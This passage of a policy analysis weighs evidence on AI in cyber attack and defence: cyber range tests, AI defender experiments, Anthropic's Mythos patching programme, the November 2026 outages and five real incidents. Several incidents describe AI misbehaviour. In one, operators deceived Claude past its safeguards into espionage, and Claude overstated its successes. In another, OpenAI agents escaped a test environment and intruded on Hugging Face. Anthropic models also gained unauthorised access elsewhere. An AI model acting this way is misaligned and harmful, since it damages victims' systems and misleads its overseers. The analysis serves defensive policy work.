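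However, many real security teams may not be good enough to exploit this weakness. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a 2026 exercise in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent its own human attackers against two operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers gained extensive control of both networks, and only one security team detected and contained the initial break-in. Two organisations are a tiny sample, but the attackers succeeded on live networks without any breakthrough in AI.

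Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that Zero Energy doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Safeguards on commercial models may not delay such attacks for long, because Haigh expects open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards, to reach similar ability during 2027. His estimate assumes a lag of four to six months. It may be slightly early, because The Decoder reports that open-weight models are further behind on whole cyber ranges than on short tasks.

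### Why the ranges don't measure the balance

Zero Energy gives the price of an attack on one fixed defence, but the offence–defence balance depends on how that price changes when the defender spends more.

Suppose a company spends €50,000 a year on monitoring, and this raises the cost of a successful break-in from €170 to €17,000. A criminal gang that expects to earn €10,000 from each victim would give up. If the same monitoring raised the cost only to €340, the gang would carry on, and the company would have wasted most of its money. AISI's measurements do not rule out either case.

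Comparing the $168 attack with the five months AISI spent building the test doesn't show the balance between attack and defence. Much of that work went into creating a realistic network, which a real company already has. The company could also pay for the same kind of attack on itself, see which route the model took and close it.

AISI ran a similar test on its own cloud computing system. A frontier model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data, and which a routine review would probably have missed. AISI reports that the model's usage cost less than £150 and the whole project less than £1,000. However, finding one route is only part of the defender's job, because an intruder can use any route that remains open.

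The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance between attackers and defenders as hard to predict because tools for finding vulnerabilities can help both sides. Higher scores on attack tests could therefore be followed by better defence, but only experiments that include a defender can measure the improvement.

### Experiments with AI defenders

Such experiments are few and small. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender, which could strengthen the network and respond during the attack. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet et al., 2026) came closer to testing claim 3, because it compared conventional rules alone with the same rules plus a language model. The rules specify how the system responds to known signs of attack. The table gives some of the main results.

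| Test network | Defence without AI | Attacker's success without AI defence | Attacker's success with AI defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of 6 and 30 computers (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | No active defender | 100% of targets | None, with the best strategy |
| Military intelligence network (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | No active defender | All 16 computers | None |
| Company network (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | No active defender | 11 of 13 computers | 45% fewer computers, at a third of the speed |
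| Company and industrial network, attack with unclear signs (Boboila and colleagues) | Fixed rules | All 5 protected targets | None |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues show that an AI defender can be much better than no defender, but not that the defender had to be AI. A human administrator or an ordinary script might have closed some of the same gaps. The attacker also had only an hour on the networks of 6 and 30 computers. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, or for a company that sells cyber ranges, so independent replication would be valuable.

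They argue that attackers and defenders benefit equally when models improve, because both use the same models. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. They would have to repeat the contest with several generations of models and see whether the attacker's success rate stayed the same.

For Europe, the most interesting result may be about alias2-mini, a small model that can run on a customer's own computers. On the simpler networks, it protected as many targets as Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. On the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster, but it locked itself out and failed to replace stolen login details. The attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender. A locally controlled model may be good enough for routine protection, while harder cases still need a better one.

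Boboila and colleagues tested seven attacks on two live ranges. When an intruder kept returning with stolen login details, the rules ended each session but never blocked the login. The language model, which had a memory of the earlier failures, blocked it. Adding the model to the rules never worsened the results for attacks the rules could already handle. But the attacker retried from a fixed list of alternatives and didn't adapt to the defence, as a capable AI or human might.

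The language model also depended on conventional tools. Even the best model was 3.7 times too slow to keep up with the raw security logs, and processing them would have cost $37 million a year, so ordinary software had to condense them first. The rules also kept working if the language model's supplier had an outage or refused a request. Such a fallback is a sensible precaution for anyone who rents AI from abroad.

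AI defenders can also fail through their own errors. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports 18 trials against an attack modelled on the criminal group DarkSide. The defenders contained the attack in 13. In four others, the system rejected their instructions because the format was wrong, and in one they decided to do nothing. Formatting errors are probably easier to fix than poor judgement, but either would harm the victim in a real attack.

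In another kind of experiment, AI attackers and defenders compete over the same systems. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU cybersecurity law, reports 23 such contests, in which the defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the defenders won. When defenders had to keep services running and stop every intrusion, the difference between the sides was no longer statistically significant. The paper treats this as an equilibrium, but 23 contests may be too few to detect an advantage.

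### Speed and the case for AI

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the strong version of claim 3. It argues that human-scale defence is insufficient because AI agents can keep probing thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. According to figures that Boboila and colleagues cite, intruders now take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to a second, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A human analyst who has to read an alarm and decide what to do will often be too late.

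This is a strong argument for automatic defence, which doesn't have to use AI. In BlueSTAR, the fixed rules respond fastest, and the language model works more slowly on attacks that the rules don't recognise. The best case for AI is therefore that attackers will find more and more ways round fixed rules. Zero Energy makes this more believable, because the two Astra models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

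Haigh puts more weight on conventional measures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said that Britain already has the tools and standards to protect itself from conventional and AI-powered attacks. His advice includes disconnecting old systems, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. He also wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which many could probably manage only with much more automation.

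None of these experiments tested a staffed human security team against a frontier AI attacker, or compared such a team with AI defenders on the same budget. Zero Energy would be a good place to do both. One group of runs could add experienced analysts, a second could spend the same money on better rules and faster patching, and a third could spend it on AI defenders. If only the runs with AI defenders kept GPT-6.2 Astra out, that would strongly support claim 3. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy had no responders.

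## Anthropic's Mythos model and the effort to patch software first

Attack tests leave out defenders' ability to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attack begins. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic started a large effort to do this with AI. It gave selected defenders its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws, instead of releasing it to everyone. The results so far suggest that finding flaws is no longer the hard part.

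### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic gave its reasons on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software first, and wanted time to build safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous answers.

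The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a computer running OpenBSD crash that computer. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Developers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

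Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the start of Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

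European defenders therefore depended on Anthropic's choice of partners and, in June, also on the US government's permission. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Glasswing members move to the least restricted level, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

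Not everyone accepts that Mythos was special. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls the launch a fantastic PR move and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's experience suggests that it is at least much better than Anthropic's earlier models. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla discovered and repaired 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned up less than a tenth as many in version 148. But Anthropic's lead over other developers was probably short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos on a British cyber range that same month, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), thinks that skilled experts can get comparable results from existing models.

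### One flaw against all of them

A defender has to close every usable flaw in a program, because an attacker needs only one to break in. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw. With 100 flaws, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Closing half of them lowers this only to 92%. The chance falls to 40% with 10 flaws left and 5% with one left. Most of the benefit comes near the end of patching, so a defender who stops halfway gains little.

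Defenders have advantages too. A company can search its code before it releases a program, and any flaw it removes then never needs a patch. Once every user has installed the patch for a flaw, no attacker can exploit it. Many attacks, like the one on Linux, need several flaws in a row, so fixing any one of them blocks that route.

When attackers and defenders can both find flaws quickly, the outcome depends on how long defenders take to get from discovery to an installed patch. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw in two days. People take 30 days to confirm and report it, the program's maintainers take 14 days to write a patch, and a hospital takes another 30 days to install it. The hospital is vulnerable to that flaw until day 76.

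The last 30 days of this period may be the most dangerous. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changes and work out the flaw. If this takes them a day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even if no attacker knew about the flaw before the patch came out. Finding the flaw in one day instead of two does not shorten this exposure, but installing the patch within a week reduces it to six days.

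Installing patches quickly doesn't help against attackers who find a flaw first, and such attacks have become common. Research by Google's security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Issues ‘Code Red’ After Global Outage Exposes Software Security Weaknesses* reports that by 2025 attackers were exploiting flaws an average of about a week before a patch was available. Defenders then need to find the flaw earlier or rely on other protection, such as separating networks.

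### From discovery to repair

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, based on a survey of some partners, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities from April to July. It estimated that the true impact was at least five times higher.

Better figures on repair are available for Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The May figures for reports and patches come from the security site Openwall (2026), which copied them from Anthropic's dashboard, and the November figures come from the dashboard's latest version.

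| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Even the 629 patched flaws may remain unfixed on many computers, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not users install it.

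Part of the delay comes before a report reaches the maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94% of them as real. Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report them all. In its May update, Anthropic said some maintainers had also asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. The update said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count of 75 patches for 530 serious flaws, unless the average covers only flaws that maintainers did patch.

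The security research firm VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September. The gap between 217 and 629 may be partly due to timing, because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after a waiting period. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that duplicates are a problem and that removing them lowered some of its totals in November.

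Some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If other projects had similar results, far fewer than 4,458 patches are missing, but maintainers still must spend time on the false reports.

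VulnCheck identified 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported, and attackers had exploited only two of them. For all vulnerabilities published in 2026, the known exploitation rate is 1,363 in about 100,000, which would give six in 442. The low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that the project is working, since its purpose is to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

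The open-source figures probably make repair look slower than it is elsewhere. Companies using Anthropic's tool to scan their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks in May, with a commercially available model. These companies employ the people who write the fixes, whereas much open-source software depends on volunteers.

### Faster finding or faster patching

Between May and November, the total number of Anthropic's reports to maintainers grew by about 149 a week, and the number of known patches by about 23 a week. The next table starts from similar rates and varies one factor at a time. It assumes that every report is correct and every system has every flaw.

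| | Flaws found per week | Patches that maintainers can write per week | Share of systems that install each patch | Known flaws without a patch after 24 weeks | Flaws closed on an average system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 25 | 60% | 3,000 | 360 |
| Finding twice as fast | 300 | 25 | 60% | 6,600 | 360 |
| Patching twice as fast | 150 | 50 | 60% | 2,400 | 720 |
| More systems updated | 150 | 25 | 90% | 3,000 | 540 |
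| Patching eight times as fast | 150 | 200 | 60% | 0 | 2,160 |
| Finding twice as fast, patching eight times as fast | 300 | 200 | 60% | 2,400 | 2,880 |

At the starting point, patching twice as fast doubles the number of flaws fixed, while finding flaws twice as fast more than doubles the backlog and makes no system safer. Faster finding helps only once maintainers can patch everything they receive, as in the last two rows.

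The flaws in the backlog existed before anyone found them, so the backlog itself isn't a new danger. A longer list can even help if maintainers fix the worst flaws first. Suppose one flaw in 20 is critical. If defenders find 150 flaws a week, seven or eight will be critical, and if they find 300, 15 will be. Maintainers who can write 25 patches a week could fix all the critical flaws in either case, so doubling the rate of discovery would double the number of critical flaws they fix. But someone has to review the reports to work out which flaws are critical, and that is one of the jobs with too few people to do it.

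AI may also speed up repair, as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge suggests, but people would still have to check and install each patch. For quick results, a European government could pay open-source maintainers and reviewers without waiting for a European frontier model.

### ENISA's advice

ENISA's July 2026 paper on frontier AI calls for Europe to treat cybersecurity as a strategic reason to invest in AI, because European organisations need access to AI models and need to develop their own. This point comes from a list of views that ENISA heard from others, including industry, so it supports claim 4 less strongly than the agency's own finding would. The list also includes the advice that security fundamentals matter "more than ever" and that resources should shift from finding flaws to choosing which to fix, fixing them and reducing risk in other ways.

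Figures from one company help explain this advice. It published about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using tools based on frontier AI, the number rose to about 500 a day. Even a large company would have trouble writing and testing that many patches.

ENISA also describes an "authority gap". In many organisations a committee has to approve changes to important systems, but an automated attack may leave only minutes to act. Operators of critical services may therefore have to let software install patches without approval, although a bad update could shut down the service. Federal News Network's commentary *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026) also attributes slow patching in American government agencies more to approval than to a lack of staff or tools. Officials hesitate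 to approve a patch when they lack adequate data and a mistake could end their careers. AI might help by testing patches faster, but someone also has to decide in advance who may act and who takes the blame.

The commentary also reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos found no new way into properly configured, fully patched systems. That would be a strong argument for basic security practices such as patching and proper configuration, but the commentary gets other details of those tests wrong, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may find a way in.

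ENISA still thinks AI is necessary for defence. It wants systems that detect and respond to attacks at machine speed, with people making the important decisions. It intends these tools to work alongside security fundamentals, so the paper supports a moderate form of claim 3, in which AI is one necessary part of defence.

ENISA worries that small European manufacturers won't be able to afford the newest models for testing their products. One of its ideas is to train European models for cyber defence on Europe's incident reports, malware samples and other security data, which would probably cost far less than building a frontier model. The data could also help Europe bargain with foreign suppliers.

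There may not be much time to patch software. ENISA expected open-weight models to reach the level of Mythos within 9 to 12 months, or by about mid-2027. Criminals as well as European defenders could then download such a model.

### The outages of November 2026

ENISA also warned that more frequent patching could cause more disruption. Four months later, between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures hit American companies and government agencies. An analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan in TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) found that this was probably the worst run of technology outages in 13 years. The table gives the causes as the organisations and officials described them, and draws mainly on the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

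| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to urgent security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a July fix, extra traffic and missing server capacity | No evidence |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A new router that flooded the network | No: a hardware problem |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting its own hardware | Possible: the Treasury secretary blamed security patches for bank outages |
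| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | Unclear |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

United Airlines and Marriott also had outages that week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

The NSA outage is the clearest case of a patch that caused trouble. In October, researchers using AI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to patch immediately or take their systems offline. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the NSA's classified network went down nearly four weeks after that warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said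 that patching for PHP had stopped some systems from restarting properly, including at the NSA. The agency was apparently still patching nearly a month after it had told others to patch immediately.

Microsoft's outage is a poor example of a rushed fix. Microsoft introduced the faulty fix gradually over several weeks in July, and it ran for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that tests missed the defect because they used weaker machines, while the problem was worse on newer ones. On 12 November an automatic shift in traffic triggered the defect while 14% of the capacity was out of service. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected type of server in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft has not said whether the July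 fix was for security.

It is unclear how much rushed patching contributed to the other outages. Two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov/FCW that most of these outages appeared to come from rapid patching, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate failures during maintenance and technical changes, but also that patching was speeding up. A consultant who works with technology executives writes in Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) that pressure on overworked staff probably contributed to some outages, but claims no inside knowledge. None of these accounts shows that anyone skipped a test they would normally have run.

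More patches can cause more outages even if nobody rushes. Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one failure would be 6% in a month with 63 fixes and 71% in a month with 1,235. The risk to any one customer would be lower, since nobody uses all of Microsoft's products.

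Microsoft took five or six days to get a recent urgent fix to all its systems, and according to internal memos, it now wants to do this within 60 minutes. That would give attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its patch is published, but it would also leave almost no time to try the fix on a few machines first. Even a gradual rollout over several weeks didn't reveal the defect in the July fix. Microsoft therefore also wants to separate its regions so that a failure in one can't spread to the rest.

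Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, expects such disruption to continue for months. In the same television programme, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent compared it to a sore arm after a vaccination (Milovanovic, *Microsoft president warns more mass outages are coming*). The comparison fits best when a patch closes a flaw that attackers would have used, but they are known to have exploited only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who gave this figure in CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026), concludes that defenders with few resources should first work out which flaws need attention.

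A hospital could patch its public website within hours, since anyone on the internet can attack it and patients can manage without it for an afternoon. It could spend several days testing a patch for its intensive care monitors and keep them on a separate network in the meantime. Cisco and OpenAI have also released a free tool that is supposed to shield vulnerable systems while their owners test the permanent fix.

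## Cyberattacks carried out with AI in 2025 and 2026

Real attacks test claim 3 in ways that simulated ones can't, because the victims have staff, customers and forgotten equipment. But they are harder to learn from, because victims keep many details secret and nobody can repeat the attack against a different defence. The table compares five prominent cases using the same four questions.

| Attack | What the AI did | How someone noticed | What stopped it | Did the defence need AI? |
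|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Most of the hands-on work, by Anthropic's estimate | Anthropic saw suspicious use of its model | Account bans | AI helped the investigation, but the bans didn't require it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The whole intrusion | An alarm system that uses AI | Closing the flaw, rebuilding computers, replacing login details | AI saved days of analysis |
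| European Commission, October 2026 | Unclear, though the attackers used an AI tool | Not public | Partly, taking applications offline | Not public |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Nothing that anyone has established | Apparently from the damage | Not public | No sign that it did |
| Binance, October 2026 | The victim's own AI tool helped the attackers reach more computers | Binance detected the theft under way | Locking systems and freezing funds, after huge losses | Unclear |

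The supermarket attack added to European alarm about AI-powered attacks and shows how much damage attackers can do through old equipment.

### Espionage with Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

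The human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests. Claude then explored the networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen login details and sorted the stolen data by value to spies. The operators' role was mostly to approve each move to a new stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

That share depends on what counts as work. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives times, Claude worked for one to six hours and a person for two to 20 minutes. By time alone, the model did at least 86% of the work in each. But time understates the contribution of a person who decides whether an attack goes ahead. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the system that gave Claude its tasks.

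Outside experts had broader doubts. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other defenders check the account or search their own networks for the same intruders. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI and ended its report by advising security teams to use it.

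Parts of the report are embarrassing for Anthropic, however, which makes it more believable. The operators got past Claude's safeguards long enough to launch their campaign. Claude's output also overstated its successes, listing login details that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Tentler's doubt now looks weaker, because by December 2026 models were taking over whole simulated networks without help. Anthropic is still the only source for the 80–90% figure.

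Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned the affected organisations. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, but banning an account doesn't require AI. Bans can't stop anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. They also give limited support to claim 4, because a European developer could monitor its own customers in the same way, but attackers could use another company's model.

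### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into part of its network and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend. OpenAI later reported that the agents were its own models and had left a test environment, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intruder. It uses language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise of its security systems, and a combination of these warnings exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face later changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the AI may have raised the alarm well before a person acted on it.

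The security team then used its own AI agents to work out what the attacking agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team used them to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen login details and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

The team had first tried frontier models from commercial suppliers, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because a log of real attack commands looks much like an attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that a model from a leading American company had failed at the task. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's computers. Running the model in-house also meant the team did not have to send the stolen login details in the log outside the company.

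Of the five cases, this one supports claim 3 most strongly. But Hugging Face removed the intruder by conventional means, closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected computers and replacing the login details. Without AI, the team could probably have done this a few days later, and the harm from the delay would have depended on what the agents did in the meantime. Hugging Face's business is built on openly shared models, so the lesson it draws about them also serves its commercial interests.

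For claim 4, the case is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves, but it doesn't show that the model has to be European. *Just as in space, Europe is also capable of defending itself* (Il Foglio, 2026) warns that using a Chinese model creates a potential dependence on a non-democratic country. That is a reasonable worry about future versions, but not about the copy that Hugging Face already has. American suppliers could also solve much of the problem by vetting defenders in advance and giving them less restricted models, as Anthropic began to do on a larger scale in October, though a victim that hadn't been vetted when an attack started would still lack access to those models.

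Smaller victims may not have the computers to run such a model. One commenter on the disclosure said four of Nvidia's small Spark machines would be enough for GLM-5.2. If that is right, a hospital group or a national security agency could keep a model ready for emergencies without access to a gigafactory, the EU's name for a very large AI computing centre.

Ursula von der Leyen cited the incident in her State of the Union speech in September, although it wasn't an attack by a foreign power or criminals. CERT-EU lists three more incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Europe can't deter accidents like these with sanctions or threats, so it would need good defences even if nobody were trying to attack it.

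### The campaign against the European Commission

On 19 November 2026 the European Commission confirmed that attackers had used AI against it. This was the first time the EU had reported an attack with an AI tool, according to the Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). Politico had broken the story that morning, with many details that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not confirm.

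| | Confirmed by the Commission | Reported by Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Detected on 22 October, confirmed as an attack on 26 October | Disruption for at least ten days |
| Tool | A publicly available AI tool | ARTEX |
| Systems | Several applications, which the Commission took offline as a precaution | Sysper, which handles payslips and working hours; the medical reimbursement system; translation tools |
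| Data | No evidence of a breach affecting "staff as a whole" | A possible loss of large amounts of personal data |
| Attacker | No public attribution | No public attribution |

The two accounts of the data don't necessarily conflict, because the Commission's wording doesn't rule out a breach that affected only some of its staff. Politico also reported an urgent meeting of the Commission's highest crisis management body, according to The Paypers (2026). Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that Regnier wouldn't say whether the attack was over, only that "many elements have been contained".

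Regnier called it "an AI generated cyber campaign", which could mean anything from an AI that chose its own route through the network to people who used AI to scan for weaknesses. ARTEX, the tool reportedly used, makes extensive automation plausible. It is a framework for penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* traces it to a developer known as Autumn-27, who added language models to an existing Chinese scanning program and released the result in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), ARTEX communicates with several AI agents and users can connect it to different language models, so how well it works probably depends on the model they choose.

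Attackers were using ARTEX by August. Its developer said it was only for authorised tests and withdrew the code in October, but other people had already copied it. The research company Censys found around 1,500 copies running on the internet, about a tenth of them on machines that also ran a program often used in attacks. Some of the others may belong to honest testers.

Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that some intruders using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The warning adds that people with minimal technical skill can use ARTEX to attack several targets at once. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

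The Commission took four days to confirm that it was under attack. If the intruders moved at the speed the FBI describes, they could have gained control of important systems on the first day. This would support the speed-based version of claim 3, but the Commission hasn't said how fast they moved or how it noticed them. Regnier also declined to say whether the Commission had used AI to defend itself.

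There is therefore no public evidence from this case on whether AI was necessary for defence, though people have still drawn conclusions about it. Chris Dimitriadis, of the professional association ISACA, responded that such attacks will continue until organisations adopt AI for defence as fast as criminals adopt it for attack. He also called for better recruitment and training, which would help whether or not organisations use AI for defence.

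CERT-EU had warned about ARTEX on 5 November, two weeks before the public learned of the attack. According to *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack* (Evans, 2026), the warning said that ARTEX exploits misconfigurations as well as software flaws. The owner of a misconfigured system, such as a database that accepts connections without a password, can correct the setting without waiting for a patch. But a large institution first has to find it among thousands of systems, and AI may be very useful for that. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* says that the agency has built an AI system to test for such weaknesses, and that defenders who adopt AI systematically can make real gains.

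### Supermarket refrigerators and blood banks

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, butchers and food businesses. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and shops had to throw away their fresh and frozen food. The attack also started at least 15 fires. The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026).

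French intelligence and cybersecurity agencies blame Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for the supermarket refrigerator hacks. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that the agencies based this on the attackers' online infrastructure, similarities to the unit's earlier attacks and traces of Farsi. Iran denies involvement.

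None of this evidence shows that the attackers used AI. According to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, French investigators found that the attackers had used a scanning tool made in China to look for refrigeration units on the public internet. Such scanners don't need AI, although the attackers could have used a language model to prepare the attack without leaving any sign of it.

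The attackers probably didn't need much help, since ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* reports that they exploited a known flaw. Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer of controllers that the attackers targeted, said in AFP's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) that most of the affected equipment was too old to receive security updates and that it had long advised supermarkets to replace it. AI that writes patches would have been little use unless Danfoss had agreed to issue them for these products.

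In early November, similar attacks hit more than 100 businesses in at least 11 European countries, including British meat suppliers. Attackers also tried to heat the refrigerators at French blood banks, where employees quickly moved some of the blood to other cold stores. Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) reports that American agencies urged operators to take refrigeration controllers off the internet. Disconnecting the controllers and keeping a spare refrigerator would be just as useful against attackers who had AI.

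France has opened a criminal investigation into the unit's leaders and wants European sanctions to deter further attacks. Poland has also called for deterrence. France has not attributed the second wave to anyone, and Italy's foreign minister has said pro-Russian activists may be responsible, so it is unclear whom Europe would have to deter.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's own account, summarised in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), describes months of preparation:

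- In June an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a program that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but they had already learned who worked on its digital wallets.
- In September they invited another engineer to fake job interviews and got him to download malicious code onto a company computer.
- On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' computers.
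- Nine days later, they used one of those computers and stolen login details to move the money.

The FBI blames North Korea, which rejects the accusation.

Binance hasn't said what the internal AI tool was or how the attackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. In general, a company's AI assistant is most useful when it can read internal documents, run programs and reach other systems, but an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may be able to exploit that access by giving the assistant instructions.

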